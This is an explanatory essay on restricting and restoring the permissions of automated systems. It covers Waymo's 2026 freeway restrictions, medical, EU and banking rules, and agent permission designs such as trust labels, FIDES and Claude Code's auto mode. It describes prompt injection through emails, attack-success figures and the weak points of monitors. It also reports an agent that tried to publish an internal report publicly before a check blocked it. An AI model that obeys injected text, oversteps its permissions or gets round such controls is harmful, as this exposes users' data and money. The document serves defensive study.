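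Requiring an error-free test can keep out good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.1% has only a 74% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error, but a 92% chance of making at most one error in 473. A company that can run the longer test may therefore prefer it, but it has to choose beforehand. Suppose it plans on 299 cases and extends the test to 473 only if it sees one error. A system with an error rate of 1% then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If the company can instead repeat the 299-case test with new cases after every failure, the same system has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. Whoever judges the result therefore needs to know about any failed attempts.

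Cases from easy conditions do not count toward restoring a permission, however many there are. Suppose a robotaxi encounters a closed freeway lane once in 1,000 trips and drives into half of those lanes. Its error rate over all trips is 0.05%, so it has an 86% chance of completing 299 trips without an error. It has a 74% chance of encountering no closed lanes in those trips. To show that it enters fewer than 1% of closed lanes, the company needs 299 encounters with closed lanes, which would take about 299,000 ordinary trips.

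The company can collect these cases faster by building lane closures on a test track, or by sending cars with safety drivers to real ones. But 299 passes along the same row of cones in daylight are closer to one case than to 299. The cases have to include night work, missing signs, cones that a truck has knocked over, and the situation that led to the restriction. Cases from before a software update count only if the company can show that the update didn't change how the car behaves in them.

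Distance is a weak measure for the same reason. The California DMV requires 50,000 miles of testing at each phase before it lets ordinary-sized autonomous vehicles carry the public. If a car meets a closed lane every 1,000 miles, it will meet 50 in that distance, and even if it handles them all correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate at closures will be about 6%. A draft of the rules (California DMV, 2025) came closer to counting only relevant evidence by requiring 100,000 test miles within the intended operational design domain.

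### Waymo's freeway driving in 2026

Waymo began driverless freeway rides in November 2025, then withdrew and restored its cars' permission to drive on freeways several times in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo's safety committee began to review the events on 20 April. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had taken measures to improve how the cars detected and responded to closures.

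On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and addressed the root causes. On 8 June the company decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

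The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them more priority, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a zone anyway. It started installing the update on 16 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that public rides returned gradually from 29 July, starting in Phoenix.

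*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem recurred, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone on US Route 101. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) describes another car trying the next day to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo narrowed its approved operating conditions on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed, according to Boursorama's translated Reuters report, *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 incidents.

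On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets the same day. On 19 November it filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. As of 30 November it had no final remedy, so the cars were staying off freeways, much as they had stayed off flood-prone roads after the San Antonio incident.

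Waymo was quick to restrict driving in May, but its conditions for lifting the restrictions were weak. The first restriction was to last until the company had put its measures in place, and the second until it had addressed the root causes. Neither condition specified how well the repaired cars had to perform. Waymo may have tested the new software extensively, but the recall report doesn't include the number of construction zones the updated cars handled correctly. The cars also failed in different ways, missing signs on ramps in April and driving between cones from an adjacent lane in May, so success with the first kind of closure was little evidence about the second.

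A few days without an incident are weak evidence that a change worked, as Waymo's change of 6 November shows. Waymo had eight incidents in 37 days, or about one every 4.6 days. If they occurred independently and the change had no effect, there was still a 52% chance of three days without an incident. To show with 95% confidence that the change had at least halved the rate, Waymo would have needed about 28 days without an incident, with as much freeway driving as before. It would have needed even longer in practice because the incidents came in clusters, with three cars on 5 November and three on 9 November.

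When failures cluster, a fleet may also be able to respond after the first one. If the seven cars in May met the same closure one after another, a rule that barred every car from that stretch of road after the first entry could have kept most of them out. Such a rule needs no retraining, and nobody has to know why the first car failed.

Waymo updated its software in late 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses with flashing lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. NHTSA is investigating whether the update failed.

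### Who should lift a restriction

Until November, Waymo decided when to impose and lift its own freeway restrictions. California's order gave the state the decision to lift them. The order lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The DMV will review evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The agency noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions.

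The DMV has had the power to do this only since April 2026. Before then, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in 2023, the DMV did not want to go that far, so it persuaded the company to halve its fleet. It can now impose narrower limits, for example on road types or hours, or require a test driver in the car. A company may ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data showing how it has addressed the problem. Smaller penalties probably make a regulator more willing to act early. Koopman called the freeway order "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" and a good thing, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

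Someone outside the company should have a say in the decision because the company doesn't bear all the harm of a mistake. Suppose returning to freeways earns a company 100 units a day and causes 150 units a day of expected harm, of which the company bears 60 through damages and lost business. The company gains 40 units a day, while road workers and other drivers lose 90. Waymo has strong reasons to return to freeways. Koopman thinks airport trips, which are much slower without freeways, make up a large part of the business it could win.

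Regulators have the opposite bias. The public will blame the DMV for a crash after it lifts the order, but hardly anyone will blame it for slower trips to the airport while the order is in force. Keeping the order too long could also do harm if the cars drive more safely on freeways than the people who would drive instead. Both biases are easier to control if the regulator announces the test when it imposes the restriction, specifying the kinds of closure, the number of cases, the errors allowed and a deadline for its own answer. The DMV's public condition contains no such numbers.

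Withdrawing a permission can stop the collection of new data. Waymo avoids this by continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. If a specialist brakes because the car is heading for the cones, Waymo should count that as an error, even though the car never entered the lane.

### What medical, EU and banking rules require

Medical regulators, the European Union and US bank supervisors have also decided who may change a system's limits. Their general rules rely mainly on monitoring and human decisions, not on automatic contraction:

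| Rules | Who may loosen a limit | Contraction during use | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| US change control plans for medical devices | Manufacturer, within a plan the regulator has authorized | Not generally required | Set out in the plan and in general device rules |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider, within changes assessed beforehand | People must be able to stop the system, but automatic contraction is optional | Required |
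| US bank guidance of 2011 | Bank, with independent validation | Not required, but control staff can restrict use | Expected |

**Medical devices.** A manufacturer that changes an AI medical device may need a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 2022 law lets the FDA authorize a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another submission. The agency's December 2024 guidance describes the plan's three parts: the planned modifications, the protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

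For the mammography systems whose recall rates jumped after a change of equipment, a manufacturer could ask for permission to reset the recall threshold at each hospital, within a stated range. The protocol might require that the system, at its new threshold, recall at most 8% of women and find at least 90% of cancers on images from the new equipment. A hospital can check the recall rate in days, but checking the detection rate takes much longer because, if eight women in 1,000 have cancer, 2,000 examinations contain only 16 cancers. Collecting 100 cancers would take 12,500 examinations, so the protocol would probably have to use stored images from several hospitals with the same equipment.

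Such a plan makes restoration quicker because the regulator has agreed to the test in advance. It covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw, and the device has to stay within its intended use. A system that assists radiologists would probably need a new review before it could read scans alone. The plan is optional, and the guidance doesn't generally require a device to withdraw functions when its inputs get worse.

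The EU AI Act covers high-risk AI in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices, but mostly leaves road vehicles to their own approval laws. Article 15 requires accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as a way to achieve robustness but does not require them. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system can override it or stop it safely.

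Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, the provider must collect and analyze data on the system's performance after sale. Article 26 requires an organization using the system to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if the organization has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty to restrict the system depends on a person noticing the problem. A monitor that withdraws permission only for the doubtful actions could help an organization comply, though the Act does not prescribe one.

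Before loosening limits, the provider has to consider whether the change is a "substantial modification", meaning one that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance and included in the original assessment are exempt, which resembles the American plans. If a hiring system's documentation explains how its confidence threshold may move between 90% and 95%, moving it within that range should not require a new assessment, but removing the person who reviews rejections might.

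The dates when these duties take effect are less settled than the duties themselves. The 2024 text set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk requirements and 2 August 2027 for those covering AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a provider needs to check which date applies to its system.

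**Banks.** In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk. Regulators have since revisited it, so banks need to check the current version. In the 2011 version, the regulators told banks to have people independent of a model's developers validate it, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with outcomes. They also said control staff should have the authority to restrict the use of models.

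For example, a bank might let a model approve loans of up to $50,000 on its own. If the incomes of new applicants start to look unusual, control staff could lower the limit to $20,000 that day. Restoring the original limit would take longer, because the validators need to see how recent loans perform and borrowers may take a year or more to default. In the meantime, the validators could check how often loan officers overrule the model. The guidance treats a high rate of overrides as a sign that a model may need revision.

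Narrower rules can require contraction when the danger is well defined. The FAA's 2020 directive, for example, made airlines install the corrected MCAS software. In California, autonomous vehicles must stay out of an area closed for an emergency until the incident is over. Emergency officials decide when the restriction starts and ends, so it doesn't depend on the cars detecting the danger or a problem with their own sensors.

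## Software agents whose permissions change during a task

A software agent's inputs can go from reliable to doubtful within seconds during a task. Most such agents run a language model in a loop. The model reads the conversation so far and requests a tool, such as one that searches a mailbox or sends a payment. An ordinary program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The permission rule belongs in this program, which can refuse the model's requests. Rules in the model's instructions are weaker because the model may misread or ignore them.

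### Judging each request alone

Static authorization checks every request against fixed rules about who is asking and what they want to do. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes Amazon's AgentCore as one such system. Static authorization gives strong guarantees about each request but doesn't take earlier ones into account. In the paper's example, transfers of $5,000 or more need a second approval, and someone makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same account within half an hour, moving $24,000 in total while keeping each transfer below the limit.

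A running total would catch this. *Agenra* (2026) describes an authorization system with quotas, in which each approved attempt counts against the quota even if the tool then fails. This is sometimes stricter than necessary, but it stops an agent from exceeding its limit by retrying.

A total still does not reflect what the agent has just read. Paying an invoice is routine if the user typed in the account number, but much riskier if the number came from a stranger's email. That email is a poor basis for action because of who wrote it, though it may be complete and legible, unlike a blurred photograph.

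### Trust labels

A language model sometimes follows instructions in a document as if they came from its user, a problem called prompt injection. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, limit the damage by labelling every piece of data as trusted or untrusted. A result inherits the lowest label among its sources:

label(result) = lowest of label(source 1), …, label(source n)

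The conversation also has a label, which starts as trusted because the conversation contains only the developer's instructions and the user's request. It becomes untrusted once untrusted text enters the conversation. Consequential tools, such as one that sends money, run only on a trusted request. Reading a stranger's email therefore reduces the set of tools the agent may use, whatever the email contains.

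A separate label records who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both, so the program refuses to send the summary to Ann.

After a model reads a doubtful email, it is difficult to track which parts of its later writing the email influenced. This is a reason to distrust everything the model writes from then on, though doing so may seem crude. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that models paraphrase, summarize and translate what they read, and that a text can influence a later decision without any of its words reappearing.

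### An email task, step by step

Costa and colleagues consider an agent whose user asks it to read the latest three emails and, if one requests a meeting, add the meeting to the calendar. A simple agent reads the emails, which makes the conversation untrusted. When it finds a request for Friday at 3 pm and tries to create the event, the program blocks the attempt because the calendar tool requires a trusted request. This would happen even if the email came from a close friend of the user.

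Their own system, FIDES, can keep the text of the emails away from the main model:

| Step | What the main model sees |
|---|---|
| The program fetches the emails and stores their text in a variable | The variable's name |
| A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and decides whether it contains a meeting request | The name of a second variable |
| The main model opens the second variable | "Yes" |
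| The second model extracts the date, time and participants | The name of a third variable |
| The main model asks for a calendar event with those details | Confirmation of the event |

The conversation is fully trusted until the third step. The "yes" comes from untrusted text, so the last step needs a slightly looser policy that accepts a yes-or-no answer, since a single bit can hardly carry an instruction. The sender can still mislead the second model about the time or the participants, which may put a false entry in the calendar. Requiring trusted details as well would prevent this, but the agent then couldn't do the task without a person.

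Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a stricter design, CaMeL, in 2025. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL also keeps untrusted text away from the planning model, but its plan cannot depend on what the tools return.

### What the labels prevent and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested their labels on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against a simple agent without label checks, and none succeeded with the checks. Against FIDES without the checks, 21 attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the main model from opening a variable and continuing.

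The researchers marked as untrusted every type of field that the benchmark's attacks use, so the zero shows only that the checks work when the labels are right. A company would have to label fields correctly without knowing where the attacks will come from.

The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | Simple agent, no checks | Simple agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
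|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

Many of the lost banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which the rule is meant to prevent. Other tasks failed because the model handled variables poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Today's models would probably lose fewer tasks to mistakes with variables, but they still couldn't complete tasks that the policy forbids.

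Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that such comparisons understate the benefit of labels, because an agent without them normally has to ask a person before every consequential action and the benchmark doesn't count those approvals. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, they counted the approvals needed on completed tasks. An agent that always asked needed 48, a simple agent with labels that asked only when a check failed needed 32, and FIDES needed 19. They also built an agent called Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when planning. It completed 59% of tasks without any approval, compared with 24% for the agent that always asked. Labels can therefore give an agent more freedom than a fixed rule does, as long as its conversation stays trusted.

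The permission checks don't prevent ordinary mistakes. In one banking task, the user wanted a new password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The agent judged the transactions by amount alone, never opened the description, and changed the password. The checks allowed the change because the agent had seen only trusted fields.

### Weighing capacity against unobserved risk

Marín and Chaudhary propose a broader rule that doesn't depend on labels. A system should permit an action x only if

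S(x) ≥ B(x) + ε, where B(x) = U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x)

S is the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly, based mainly on how well the action fits its normal behaviour. B is an estimated upper bound on the risk that isn't visible in the single action, and ε is a safety margin. B is the sum of U, SB and RG. U covers drift in the agent's behaviour, SB covers unequal treatment of different groups of people, and RG covers the difference between how an action looks alone and what it means in a sequence. With invented values of S = 0.9, U = 0.1, SB = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the agent may make a transfer when RG is 0.1. If repeated transfers raise RG to 0.7, B + ε rises to 0.95, which exceeds S, so the rule forbids the next transfer.

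Their software, RiskGate, runs separate checks instead of adding these terms up, and any one check can block an action. In the example of the five transfers, the drift measure reaches only about 0.002 against a limit of 0.085, so it raises no alarm. A check for repeated transfers just below the approval limit blocks the fifth. By then $19,200 has been transferred, although the third transfer already meets that check's conditions as the paper states them.

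Automatic changes to RiskGate's limits may only tighten them or stop the agent. This rule, which Marín and Chaudhary call monotonic restriction, prevents an attacker from tricking the controller into relaxing its own limits. They still call it the "weakest theoretical link" in their framework, because their argument covers only one known kind of manipulation and doesn't bound the harm from others. They also prove that the controller always has a permitted move, but only because stopping always counts as one, and stopping can itself do harm, as the stalled robotaxis showed.

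If the limits become too tight, a person has to loosen them, as with a latched restriction. The paper also lets a learning algorithm adjust thresholds more slowly, using past results. That algorithm penalizes a needless block twice as heavily as a missed problem, so it may well choose looser limits, which seems hard to reconcile with a ban on automatic loosening.

Marín and Chaudhary leave quantitative testing to later work. They report no detection rates, false-alarm rates or comparisons with simpler systems, and their worked examples use assumed numbers. The argument for checking sequences is convincing even without such tests, because a rule that evaluates each transfer separately cannot calculate the total of five transfers. It remains unknown whether the full set of estimators is worth its complexity.

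### Deferring and escalating

Other designs from 2026 give the system more choices than allowing or blocking an action. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) uses a separate evaluator to score each proposed action and report how uncertain that score is. A second number is higher when people have audited fewer cases of the same kind. If either the uncertainty or this second number is too high, the system halts or passes the case on. In the paper's example, a patient reports a possible side effect and asks a hospital assistant whether to keep taking a drug. The hospital has verified little advice of this kind, so the assistant's draft reply goes to a reviewer even if its safety score is good. Like the count of relevant test cases in the medicines example, the audit measure is useful because it doesn't rely on the evaluator's own certainty.

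*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) describes a system from Ond Holdings that checks whether an action's destination is public, who owns it, whether the account is personal and whether anyone can reverse the action. The system may then allow the action, request more evidence, wait for approval, deny the action or defer it. In a test on 96 recorded action sequences, built from 24 originals, removing the information about destinations and accounts made these decisions worse.

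Wang also separates approvals that can stop an action from those that only record it. Some agent platforms report a tool's action only after the tool has run. A company that connects its permission rule to such a platform can only monitor actions after they happen, even if the screen shows an "approval" step.

Checks made before an action can also miss problems that arise while it is running. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, simulated agents that control robots and changed the conditions during execution. Systems that checked actions only beforehand detected none of these changes. Continuous monitoring detected 61% and cut unsafe continuation from 100% to 22%. More sensitive monitors detected more problems but let fewer tasks continue.

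### Permission modes in deployed agents

Developers of coding agents already let users choose between permitted sets. Anthropic's *permission modes*, the documentation for its agent Claude Code, describes these main ones:

| Mode | What the agent may do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Plan | Read and research, but not edit the user's code |
| Manual | Little beyond reading; it asks before most edits, commands and network access |
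| Accept edits | Also edit files in the working folder |
| Auto | Most actions, if a second model approves them |
| Bypass permissions | Almost anything |

According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub Copilot Chat for the editor Visual Studio Code runs read-only tools without asking but asks before using others. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode.

Claude Code's auto mode includes a small adaptive rule. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent goes back to asking the user if it can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. If Anthropic's server is supposed to review an action but returns no verdict, the agent doesn't run it. The user can loosen the mode with a keystroke, but a settings file inside a project can't switch on auto or bypass mode, so a downloaded project can't give the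 agent wider permissions this way.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, arguing that people review permission prompts poorly. Users approve 97% of them. In a study Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers may be more careful with their own code. Even so, the gap is large enough that auto mode is probably the better check on such commands.

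That is a problem for a rule that falls back on asking the user. Someone who has seen no prompts for hours may be more alert than someone who has just approved 50, but the study doesn't show whether this is true.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review mode. Repeats of the same scenario may not be independent, so the upper bound on the success rate against Anthropic's models could be about 4%, not 0.4%. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

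Agents can also start other agents. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that these subagents inherit the parent's permission mode if the parent is in auto, accept-edits or bypass mode. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a system in which authority can only shrink as it passes from parent to subagent. An agent allowed to send payments can then start a subagent allowed only to search the web. This is safer when the subagent will read pages written by strangers, but someone has to decide which permissions each subagent needs.

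### Which signals an agent can rely on

The most dependable signals are facts that the surrounding program can record without using a model. These include where a text came from, how much money the agent has spent, whether a destination is public and whether a safety check failed to return a result. A second model's assessment and drift statistics are less dependable, and the agent's own confidence is even less so because it often stays high when the data change.

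Labels that record where information came from can still be misleading. *Agenra* notes that a trusted search tool can return text written by an attacker, so the label has to describe the text rather than the tool that fetched it. In *AgentCap*, the organization running the agent sets the labels, so the model can't change them, but the organization can still get them wrong.

Data from a trusted source can still be outdated or incomplete. For example, the price list in a company's own folder may be last year's. An agent that uses it to send quotations needs the same checks on dates and missing values as any other system.

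Some errors involve no untrusted text. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt. A label limiting the report's readers to employees would have caught this, but a label for trusted sources would not.

### Tighten-only rules over long tasks

Trust labels that can only fall restrict an agent more the longer its task lasts. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of bringing untrusted text into the conversation. The probability that the conversation is still trusted is 60% after ten steps, 8% after 50 and 0.6% after 100. An agent working overnight would spend most of the night without the tools it needs for consequential actions.

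Thresholds that can only tighten can become too strict over months as false alarms accumulate. If a false alarm halves an agent's spending limit about once every ten weeks and nobody resets it, a limit of $5,000 falls to about $156 within a year.

An agent can avoid some of this by planning. If it has to pay a known supplier and research new ones, it should pay first. It can also keep untrusted text in variables, as FIDES does. When it has to read the text, a person can restore trust. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which needs a consequential tool. The user can approve ten separate actions or endorse the email once. Endorsing the email saves nine interruptions, but if the user overlooks a bad item, the agent may carry it out.

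Splitting a long job into shorter tasks, each with a fresh conversation, also restores the agent's permissions. This is safe only if the labels stay attached to whatever the agent saves. If the agent summarizes an untrusted web page in its notes and treats those notes as trusted in the next task, it regains its permissions even though nobody has checked the page.
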